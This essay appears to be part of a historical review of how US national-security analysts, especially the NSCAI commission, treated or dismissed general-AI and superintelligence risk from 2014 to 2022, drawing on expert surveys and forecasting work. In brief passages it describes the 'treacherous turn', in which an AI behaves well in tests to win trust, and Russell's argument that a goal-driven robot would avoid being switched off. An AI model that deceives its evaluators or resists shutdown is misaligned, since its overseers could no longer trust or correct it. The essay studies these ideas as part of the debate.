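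The two groups sometimes met. According to *Technology Roulette*, a University of Oxford event listing, Danzig was to discuss his report at Bostrom's institute on 16 May 2019 with Allan Dafoe, who ran its centre on the governance of AI. Each group had knowledge the other needed. Danzig and Scharre knew from decades of accidents how armies and space agencies persuade themselves to trust a machine, and Bostrom's book offers a programme manager little on that subject. Bostrom's colleagues could have explained why an off switch that works on today's weapons might not work on a system that could plan around it.

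## 2018 to 2021: the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, included specialists in catastrophic risk as well as specialists in defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, who had led the Third Offset, was vice chair. The 15 members named in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* also included Jason Matheny, who had sponsored Allen and Chan's study, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021).

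In March 2021 the commission delivered *The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Final Report* (2021), which ran to more than 700 pages. Its executive summary covers escalation, unreliable systems and autonomous weapons. Neither the summary nor the opening letter by Schmidt and Work contains the terms "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "existential", "alignment" or "loss of control". The commission discussed general AI in an introductory chapter, as something worth building.

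### What Congress asked for

Congress told the commission to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI and related technologies to meet the country's security and defence needs. NSCAI's *Preface* lists nine subjects that Congress told it to examine. Six mainly concern getting more AI or staying ahead in it: national competitiveness, technological advantage, international trends, investment in research, the workforce, and data. The other three are the risks of military use, ethics, and the future evolution of AI.

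In NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Ylli Bajraktari, who ran the staff, described the commission's mission from Congress as maintaining "the United States' advantage" in AI. This assignment naturally led the commission to ask what was holding AI back. Its answers included a shortage of experts in government, dependence on chips made abroad, slow procurement and too little money for research.

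But the mandate left room for other questions. The law's definition of AI, which NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* reproduces, did not limit the commission to narrow AI. It includes systems that work "without significant human oversight" and systems designed to "think or act like a human". Congress also asked for more on AI's evolution than the preface suggests. The full clause includes "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology", which could easily have covered a study of how people might keep control of much more capable machines.

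Three organisations pointed to this clause in their submission to the commission, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They were the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank; the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the charity that Musk had supported; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley.

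Congress was more explicit about general AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law two months before the commission finished. The act set up a separate committee to advise the president on AI, and the committee's assigned topics included "progress toward artificial general intelligence", as Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) later reminded its members. Schmidt's commission had no such instruction, which helps explain why it gave general AI little space, but not why it left out the dangers.

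### "We must win"

The commission's main finding was that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote, "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and expected federal spending of hundreds of billions of dollars in the years ahead. FedScoop headlined its coverage *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*.

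The summary recommends doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion in 2026, which implies a 32-fold increase from about $1 billion in 2021. The commission also wanted research on making AI robust and secure, but the summary gives no spending figure for it. The balance between these two kinds of research mattered a great deal if general AI was dangerous.

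Salon (2021) observed that the commission never used the term "arms race", although much of the press did when covering its work. In its summary, the commission even warned that the "race for AI supremacy" is unlike the space race. But it still framed AI as an arms race, since its main fear was that China would take the lead.

### The panel on general AI

The commission released its *Draft Final Report* (2021) for comment in January. The draft discusses general AI in a panel headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", and the panel in the final version has the same heading and opening sentence.

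In the draft, the commission contrasted existing AI with people, who can learn without labelled examples, carry skills from one task to another, and reason with a large store of common sense. It said some researchers used "artificial general intelligence" for the goal of taking AI beyond "narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". The commission wrote that more general AI would have an "enormous impact" on the economy, society and security. It considered breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but said the United States "should not shy away from" studying general AI and working to achieve it.

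The panel treats general AI only as a research goal. Its mention of security comes closest to acknowledging a danger, but could equally refer to a military benefit. The commission kept the White House council's 2016 forecast that general AI was decades away, but reversed JASON's advice against spending much on general AI research. It did not mention human extinction, which the council had raised before setting the subject aside.

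It also gave no source for the forecast. The panel's only footnote supports a sentence about efforts to build general AI and cites two online lists of companies, one titled "9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI". This is weaker evidence than the White House offered in 2016.

Two pages before the panel, the commission wrote that forecasting AI was difficult. It said that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems that could write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose", and cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 in a footnote. That surprise was a reason to give a range of dates for general AI, even though it didn't prove that general AI was close. The commission gave only the far end of the range. Its introduction also said that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise", because people could see how research would turn into applications before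 its full effects on security arrived, but by the commission's own account few people had foreseen what GPT-3 could do.

GPT-3 also had a weak and unreliable form of each ability that the panel reserved for people. The commission was right that important research remained, but OpenAI's paper, cited in the footnote, described a system that could already partly do what the panel placed decades in the future.

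### Threats that need an enemy

In a footnote to the draft's first chapter, the commission defines a threat as "an adversary capability paired with a vulnerability" that can cause harm. The chapter introduces five threats from AI, starting with disinformation, the harvesting of personal data and faster cyber attacks. An AI system that escaped the control of its American developers would not fit the footnote's definition unless the AI itself counted as the adversary.

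The commission readily imagined catastrophes caused by an enemy. In a 2020 paper on the pandemic, which GCRI, FLI and CHAI quoted, the commission's executive director wrote that it took "no leap of imagination" to foresee someone using a pathogen engineered to be deadlier than COVID-19. In its final summary, the commission accordingly called for biosecurity to become a top priority in national security policy.

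Accidents do come up, mainly in two of the 16 chapters. Chapter 4 is about autonomous weapons. NSCAI held that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorises their use and engineers have designed and tested them properly. It opposed a global ban as neither feasible nor in the US interest. It also accepted that unchecked use of these weapons around the world could make wars start or escalate by accident, and it proposed three remedies:

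- The United States should publicly affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same.
- It should set up talks with its competitors about how AI affects stability in a crisis.
- It should develop international standards for building, testing and using autonomous weapons.

Some of this came from outside advice. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021), Michael Klare, who writes on defence and arms control, reported that arms-control experts met the commission's representatives on 24 November 2020. The experts argued that commanders who relied on AI in battle might escalate too quickly, perhaps even to early and unintended use of nuclear weapons. They thought the danger would be worse if both sides relied on AI and the fighting became too fast for anyone to follow. In a RAND wargame published in 2020, fast autonomous systems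 had also led to unintended escalation. The experts wanted automated "tripwires" that would block an escalatory step until a person approved it. Klare reported that the commission adopted all their recommendations in some form.

The commission rejected a ban on autonomous weapons partly because Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", yet it wanted both countries to commit to human control of nuclear launches, which would be just as hard to verify. The difference may be that a country could gain a real advantage by secretly keeping autonomous weapons, but has much less to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country would also have little to gain from losing control of a superintelligence, so a commission that took that possibility seriously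 would have had grounds to propose similar talks.

Chapter 7 of NSCAI's *The Final Report* is about "justified confidence" in AI. The report's online contents page lists the chapter's recommendations under five areas: robust and reliable AI, cooperation between people and machines, testing, leadership, and accountability. The recommendations would have been useful whether or not general AI was coming. The Pentagon needed better ways to test neural networks, as JASON had found four years earlier.

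The commission wanted people to have confidence in AI systems because, according to the summary, if the systems are unpredictable or often fail, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them, Congress won't fund them and the public won't support them. The draft similarly warns that hurrying would be "counterproductive and dangerous" if it made Americans lose confidence in AI's benefits, and quotes the basketball coach John Wooden's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry". In these passages, the commission treats unreliability as a problem chiefly because it slows adoption. That reasoning works quite well for a missile or a translation program that fails visibly, because people stop using it. It offers much less protection against the system in Bostrom's "treacherous turn", which behaves perfectly in tests and so wins everyone's confidence.

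GCRI, FLI and CHAI had anticipated a more ordinary version of this problem. The commission had earlier described an "ethical imperative" to speed up the fielding of safe and reliable AI, and the three organisations worried that political and military incentives would favour speed over safety. They suggested that the Pentagon reward people who find faults in its systems and hold people to account for undermining trustworthy use. They also wanted each system to have a specific, well-defined purpose before anyone built it, a requirement that is harder to meet for a general AI than for a missile.

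### Critics who thought AI overrated

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University and one of the commission's best-known critics, thought it had exaggerated what AI could do. None of its best-known critics complained that it had ignored superintelligence. In the 1980s Suchman helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that opposed automating the command of nuclear weapons. After the final report appeared, she published an essay on six premises the commission had left unexamined, and discussed them with Hendrix in *AI and National Security* (2021).

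One premise Suchman questioned was that the commission was impartial. Its members included current or former senior managers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as people from universities with large defence contracts. Schmidt had called them "a representative team of America". Suchman accepted that they might have been chosen for their expertise, but pointed out that they also had an interest in more spending on AI. She thought talk of an arms race with China served that interest, because it made the spending look necessary and took attention away from ways to reduce the rivalry.

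Suchman's argument about speed is harder to answer. The commission warned that AI would shrink the time for military decisions from minutes to seconds, and that people could not defend themselves against AI without using AI too. Suchman called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, since automation makes war faster and faster war becomes a reason for more automation. The commission could fairly reply that the United States would not slow an enemy down by keeping its own defences slow. Suchman's answer was that governments should negotiate limits, and about 30 countries already supported a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The commission did propose talks on crisis stability, a step toward what she wanted, but it would not accept a ban.

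Suchman also doubted that more money would fix the faults of military AI. People can label thousands of pictures of cats and dogs to train a program because they agree on what cats and dogs are. They don't agree in the same way on who is a combatant, especially when insurgents live among civilians, so a program trained on such labels reproduces the confusion. This strong objection to automated targeting would hold even if the software recognised objects much better.

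Suchman's general view of AI has aged less well. She described AI as data analysis with a mystifying name, and said that many people in the field questioned the ideas of Bostrom and others about machines with more than human abilities. Many did, but their doubts didn't settle whether those ideas were wrong. The commission's report disappointed both Suchman, whose view of AI led her to want the commission to promise less from it, and the three organisations that had written to the commission, which wanted it to consider that AI might eventually do far more.

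Klare objected to the commission's "distinct Cold War character". In *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, published in The Nation, he compared its warnings about China to earlier claims that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles. He acknowledged that the commission opposed cutting all scientific ties with China and asked for narrower controls, but he predicted that its proposals would still turn leading universities into outposts of the Pentagon and lead to discrimination against Chinese scholars. Klare wanted Congress to ask whether AI would really decide future wars before funding a race to lead in it, but he did not ask what would happen if the winner couldn't control its machines.

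The commissioners defended the competition as real and widely supported. When they submitted the report, Work spoke of a "powerful bipartisan consensus to win the technology competition". At the same meeting, Schmidt said there was "every reason to think" that competition with China would increase, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. The charge that the commissioners only wanted a race is too simple, because they had also recommended regular high-level talks with China about the challenges of new technology and shared problems such as climate change.

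The commission had a good record on openness. It held five public meetings with about 15 hours of deliberation, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, and released over 2,500 pages in response to freedom-of-information requests. In its preface, NSCAI said it had taken on "the hardest issues with AI in public settings". Suchman, who had followed the public meetings, complained that the commissioners took the most basic questions for granted. Openness doesn't answer that complaint, because people can take questions for granted in public too.

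### Why the commission left out the danger

The commission probably did not omit these risks out of ignorance. Matheny had published research on human extinction more than a decade earlier. Horvitz had organised a panel of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009 to consider long-term questions, including whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. On 30 September 2020, GCRI, FLI and CHAI also warned the commission in writing that general AI might arrive "in coming years or decades" and deserved particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". They mentioned failures caused by a mismatch between an AI's objectives and human goals, and cited the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The draft published less than four months later still put breakthroughs decades away and mentioned no risk from them.

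However, the submission gives general AI only one sentence, at the end of a recommendation about government forecasting, while pandemics, climate change and autonomous weapons each get a paragraph. The three organisations may have thought a national-security audience would be more receptive to those subjects. A busy member of the commission's staff could have agreed with most of the submission without noticing that it described general AI as a possible threat to everyone alive.

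The need for agreement probably played a part. The commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Suppose that each of the 15 had a 95% chance of accepting a paragraph on extinction risk, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would accept it is

$$0.95^{15} \approx 46\%$$

If each member had an 80% chance, the figure would fall to about 4%. Real committees bargain, and a member who dislikes one paragraph may accept it in return for another. But a paragraph that few members care about is easy to give up. Unanimity was also partly a choice, because the commission could have published separate views on general AI, as the three organisations had urged it to do on autonomous weapons if it couldn't agree.

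Competition with China gave the commissioners another reason not to warn that the most advanced AI might escape everyone's control. They were trying to persuade Congress to spend far more on AI and the armed forces to adopt it quickly, and such a warning would have complicated that appeal. They could have included the warning and still made the appeal by arguing that a careful country should lead. They made a similar argument about democracy, contrasting American values with China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

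Several members probably also doubted the risk. Horvitz told the BBC in 2015 that he did not expect people to lose control of AI, and Schmidt publicly rejected Musk's warnings in 2018. The forecast in the panel suggests that the commission as a whole thought general AI too distant to be urgent. Such views could change. In 2025 Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed deterring rivals from trying to dominate the world through AI.

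The most likely explanation seems to be that members doubted the danger and needed to agree, with the mandate and the rivalry making it easier to leave the subject out. If most members thought the danger remote, Matheny would have had to persuade them to include something that Congress had not explicitly asked for and that might weaken their main message. He may have tried and failed, or he may have decided that better testing would be easier to achieve. The panel doesn't show which, and the recorded meetings and released papers are better places to look.

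The commissioners' case for spending on AI would also have justified saying more about superintelligence. In their letter, Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and that by the time they know enough it is often too late. They used it to argue for spending heavily on AI before anyone understood its full effects. Brundage had defended early work on superintelligence in 2015 on much the same grounds. If superintelligence was "decades away," the government would have had plenty of freedom to begin such work.

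## 2014 to 2022: the evidence about general AI that analysts could have used

The commission gave no source for its view that general AI was decades away, but it could have cited several. By early 2021 researchers had repeatedly surveyed AI experts, studied why earlier forecasts failed, and measured how much systems improved with more computing power. Some of this research supported the commission's forecast, but some suggested that general AI might arrive sooner.

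### 2014: one survey and decades of failed predictions

In 2014 the main evidence about expert opinion was the poll that Bostrom used in his book. Müller and Bostrom later described how they ran it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be if such machines came to exist.

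| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

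About two-thirds of the replies to the poll came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise. People who go to a conference on general AI probably find it more plausible than most researchers do, and they gave the highest probability of catastrophe. The most-cited authors are a better guide to the field, but Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of them answered. Those 29 still gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%. The White House council cited the poll in 2016 for the date of 2040.

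Some people refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who told Müller and Bostrom that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided" and that the questionnaire ignored the failure of all work in AI. Dreyfus had been making this case since 1965, when he compared AI to alchemy in a paper for RAND.

A sceptical analyst could point to many past failures. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of AI within a generation. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Strategic Computing, a programme that cost about $1 billion over a decade and was supposed to produce a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. DARPA cut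 back its AI work when the results fell short. Officials who remembered this had good reason to distrust new promises about AI.

The White House council knew this history. Its report, as MIRI noted, cited *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions*. In that study, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues examined Dreyfus's paper among other cases and judged that Dreyfus had been largely right about the programs of the 1960s.

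The famous failed forecasts came mostly from prominent enthusiasts, and ordinary researchers were often more cautious. The British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in about 1972, and the largest group expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. Asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. At a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those voting thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Analysts could have used both polls as evidence that experts did not always put general AI about twenty years away.

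### 2016: Go and a larger survey

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told Wired that a computer might need ten more years to beat the best players, although he disliked making predictions. Bostrom's book also suggested about a decade, based on how quickly Go programs had been improving. According to the 2018 CNAS primer, Go was hard for computers because it has around $10^{170}$ possible positions, compared with at most $10^{50}$ in chess.

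Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported in January 2016 that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player 5–0. David Fotland, who wrote another Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented". In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, about eight years earlier than Coulom had estimated.

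AlphaGo's success showed more about the limits of forecasting than about general AI. Coulom and Bostrom had both judged progress by programs written by hobbyists and small university teams, but DeepMind had far more money, staff and computing power. A forecast based on past progress can fail because someone decides to spend more, and companies were starting to spend much more on AI. Among security analysts, JASON, Kania and CNAS all discussed AlphaGo.

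*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a better survey, conducted a few months after the match against Lee. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Its threshold was higher than Müller and Bostrom's, because a machine would have to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years.

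They asked some of the respondents a similar question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 122 years away, or 2138, compared with 45 years away when the question was about tasks. The two answers should be about the same, since an occupation is a collection of tasks.

A subtler change of wording also affected the answers. Some researchers named the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, while others gave the chance that it would exist within a set period, such as 25 years. Both questions measure the same beliefs, but the researchers who named a year expected a wait about 29% shorter, after adjusting for other differences between the groups. Respondents also seem not to have checked their own answers for consistency. In every large regional group, the median researcher thought it would take at least 80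 years to automate the job of an AI researcher, although a machine able to do every task could do that job.

An analyst could have used the survey to argue for 2061 or for 2138, so quoting only one of these dates would have misled the reader. The wording of the question made less difference to the early end of the range, at least for planning purposes. Even when asked about occupations, respondents gave a 10% chance within 20 years, which was as far ahead as the Pentagon used to look in its main strategy review.

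Grace and colleagues also asked about long-run effects. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and 45% to good or extremely good outcomes combined. Respondents also read Stuart Russell's version of the argument that a capable machine with a badly specified goal would try to protect itself and gather resources. About 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. So most of these researchers did not reject the extinction argument outright but, like the White House council, treated it as a problem for later.

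The survey also found that researchers who took their first degrees in China expected human-level AI in a median of 28 years, compared with 76 years for those who took them in the United States. Many of the Chinese graduates lived abroad, so these figures do not measure opinion in Beijing. But they were a sign that beliefs might differ greatly between the two countries, which was of particular interest to security analysts because Allen and Chan had suggested that governments might act on their beliefs about superintelligence.

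Horowitz used this survey in his 2018 article, but the Congressional Research Service relied on the White House report instead.

### 2016 to 2019: driverless cars and sceptical researchers

Driverless cars gave analysts a reason to expect slow progress. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021. Neither company met its deadline. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and that its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

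In 2000 Congress set a similar goal, that a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles would operate without crews by 2015, and the Army fell far short of it.

Analysts at CNAS and elsewhere described the same brittleness in other systems, including the image-recognition program in Missy Cummings's example. Security publications covered this kind of evidence more thoroughly than any other because unreliable weapons were already a problem for their readers.

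The development of self-driving cars shows how long it takes to get from an impressive demonstration to a machine that people can trust with their lives, so it is a good guide to how soon an army could safely use AI in combat. But a program that is right 95% of the time might be useful for research even though it would be far too dangerous to drive a car. The history of self-driving cars is therefore less useful for predicting how quickly AI will improve at work where mistakes do little harm, such as drafting text or writing software that somebody can test before using it.

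Many leading researchers also rejected the extinction argument. In 2016, Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, about two-thirds chose "more than 25 years", which includes both 2042 and 2500, and a quarter chose "never". Walsh noted that Etzioni had asked a different, simpler question than Müller and Bostrom. Walsh's own poll gave median dates of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to the first of Grace's two answers.

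Some sceptics gave reasons unrelated to dates. In 2019 Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that machines would have no such instinct unless somebody gave it to them. Russell replied to LeCun online that even without that instinct, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun thought only very careless designers would build such a machine without safeguards. They disagreed less about whether Bostrom's convergent sub-goals were possible than about how easy they would be to prevent. An analyst in 2019 could find distinguished experts on both sides, but no experiment had settled the question.

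### 2020: scaling laws, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could often continue a piece of text plausibly for several paragraphs. OpenAI held back the largest version for nine months because it feared people would use the program to produce disinformation. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had much the same design but was more than 100 times larger and could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not.

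OpenAI had some reason to expect that making the program larger would help. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which reported experiments on language models of many sizes. They measured each model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. They found that loss fell smoothly as they used more computation, more data and larger models, and that some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. For computation, used as efficiently as possible, the relation was roughly

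$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, and $C_0$ is a constant. This is a power law, which means that multiplying the computation by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Ten times more computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a cut of 11%. A thousand times more cuts it by about 29%.

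If a model starts with a loss of 3, its uncertainty about the next word is roughly equivalent to a choice among $e^3 \approx 20$ equally likely words. With a thousand times more computation, its loss falls to about 2.1, which is equivalent to a choice among about eight words.

An analyst could have concluded from this law that progress was expensive but predictable. Halving the loss takes about a million times more computation, but a company can estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it. GPT-3 extended the trend by roughly another factor of 100 in computation, with only small deviations.

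The law doesn't predict which abilities a model gains as its loss falls. The second-largest version of GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers only about half the time, while the largest almost never made a mistake. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the smooth curve, and nobody knew whether further reductions in loss would bring general reasoning or only better prose. The trend also had to flatten somewhere, because human writing is partly unpredictable and the loss therefore can't fall to zero.

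Some security analysts took up these developments. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn and two CSET colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could write disinformation, and found it good at several kinds. Lohn, who had earlier written with Geist about nuclear war, published CSET's *AI and Compute* with Micah Musser in January 2022. They noted that the computing power behind record-breaking systems had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. They argued that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties would prevent this from continuing, so AI could not rely on computing power alone for another decade of progress. Such reasoned arguments against rapid progress were rare in the think-tank literature.

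In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won an international contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regarded 90 as roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2 was a narrow system, so it was weak evidence about general AI, but it was relevant to Geist's objection that even a superintelligence would need countless failed experiments before it could build weapons out of proteins. AlphaFold 2 had learned from the results of past experiments and could then predict new shapes without new ones. Designing a working machine out of proteins was a much harder problem and remained unsolved.

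The National Security Commission's draft came out two months later. Its panel on general AI cited no expert survey, no work on scaling laws and nothing on AlphaFold 2, although the draft cited the GPT-3 paper elsewhere.

### Cotra's estimate from computation

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that was CSET's main early funder, tried to turn trends in computing into a date. The result, 169 pages long according to *Biological Anchors*, a later review, was a forecast for transformative AI. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, explained the main version of the method roughly like this:

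1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does, and assume that a transformative AI would need a model about ten times that size.
2. Estimate how much trial and error the model would need to learn the hardest tasks people do, such as original research. The longer each attempt takes, the more the training costs.
3. Work out the price. For a task where each attempt takes days or months of thinking, it came to about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.
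4. Project how quickly computing will get cheaper and how much companies will be willing to spend, perhaps $1 trillion or more. Transformative AI becomes likely when they can afford the training.

To bring a million trillion dollars down to one trillion, the price has to fall by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. That takes 40 years if the price halves every two years, and 20 if it halves every year. The date therefore depends heavily on how fast the price falls, which nobody knows precisely. It also depends heavily on how long each attempt at a task has to be, which reviewers considered the report's most contentious part.

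Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* combined many such calculations. When she released it in September 2020, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Karnofsky summarized its forecast as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. By August 2022 Cotra had moved her own median about ten years earlier, to 2040, partly because she now thought that automating AI research alone might be enough to transform the world.

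Critics disagreed about whether the forecast was too early or too late. It would be too early if general AI needed a new idea that more computing power couldn't replace. It would be too late if researchers found a much more efficient way to train a model, or if AI that fell short of the target still earned enough money to speed up the rest of the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was more worried than Cotra, objected to the whole approach because a machine need not use computation the way a brain does. These objections are serious, but Cotra at least stated her assumptions, so a reader who disagreed with one could change it and see how the date moved. Readers couldn't do this with the think-tank forecasts of "many decades".

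Cotra's report circulated mainly among people already concerned about advanced AI, but anyone at CSET who wanted a forecast of general AI could have found one at the centre's own funder.

### 2022: another survey and the forecasting sites

The security scholar Michael Horowitz helped to run a survey of machine-learning researchers in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which he wrote with Baobao Zhang and others, reported the results. In the combined forecast, human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

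That summer AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, repeated most of the 2016 questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The group wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied. Their combined forecast gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2059, only two years earlier than the 2016 forecast, although GPT-3 had appeared in the six years between the surveys.

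The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, but the average had risen from 9% to 14%. A quarter of respondents put the probability at zero, and 48% put it at 10% or more. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more had grown from 49% to 69%.

AI Impacts also asked two new questions about extinction, each to a different subset of the researchers. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and its median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause this, and its median answer was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Chance differences between the groups may explain the gap, or the mention of a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The 5% is good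 evidence that many researchers did not consider the risk negligible, but it doesn't measure the risk itself, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

This survey came out too late for nearly all the reports in the period to use. The group's list of notable citations has one item from 2022, a paper on law, and nothing from a security think tank.

By then an analyst could also have checked some of the short-range forecasts from 2016. The researchers had expected AI to write simple Python algorithms in about eight years, and OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021. They had expected a robot to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant in under six years, but none could. Progress had been faster than expected with text and code and slower with physical work, as it had been with driverless cars.

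Forecasts on public sites changed more quickly than the survey results. On Metaculus, where anyone can register a prediction, the median date for a "weakly general" AI moved about a decade earlier in the spring of 2022, to around 2030. To meet this fairly low bar, a single system had to pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a mathematics exam for school-leavers and a test of common sense, and learn a difficult Atari game. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley had commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% by the following June. The actual score was 50%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. AI had again improved faster than people who followed it closely expected, although one benchmark proves little about general AI. A larger tournament in 2022 asked forecasters about extinction, but its organisers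 did not publish the results until 2023.

Security analysts did use this kind of forecasting. CSET opened its own forecasting site, Foretell, in 2020. Its early questions covered subjects such as US-China tension and the Pentagon's relations with Silicon Valley.

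## Was the dismissal reasonable on the evidence of the time?

Analysts writing between 2014 and 2022 couldn't know what AI would be able to do in 2026, so a fair judgement has to rest on what they could have read. Four tests seem reasonable:

1. Did the analyst describe expert opinion accurately, including how much the experts disagreed?
2. Did the analyst treat an unlikely but enormous harm as defence planners treat other such harms?
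3. Was the subject part of the analyst's job?
4. Could the analyst's readers have done anything useful about it?

### The case for the dismissal

Most experts did expect a long wait. Horowitz and his colleagues counted 19 surveys on the timing of human-level AI, the first from 1972. Every combined forecast fell after 2030, and most of those since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070, later than earlier forecasts. In 2019 they resurveyed 49 researchers who had answered the same question in 2016, and the group's date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to mean much, but it did not suggest growing alarm.

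Experts also doubted that machines would quickly far surpass people after reaching human level. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching that level. Half the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. The most-cited authors polled by Müller and Bostrom saw a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. If superintelligence was going to take decades to follow, governments could wait for the first human-level machines and still have time to react.

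Even an official who accepted Bostrom's whole argument in 2018 would have found no agreed policy to adopt. The people most worried about superintelligence mainly wanted money for technical research, which security think tanks don't do. The Pentagon was already using AI to search drone video, and a good report on how to test that software might have had an effect within a year.

An analyst's influence in Washington also depends on credibility with officials, and in these years many respectable people called the extinction argument science fiction. An analyst who raised it might have lost officials' attention on mobile missiles or submarine-hunting drones, where the advice was more likely to matter. That was a decent reason for even an analyst who believed in the risk to stay silent about it, but it doesn't excuse telling readers that the risk was imaginary.

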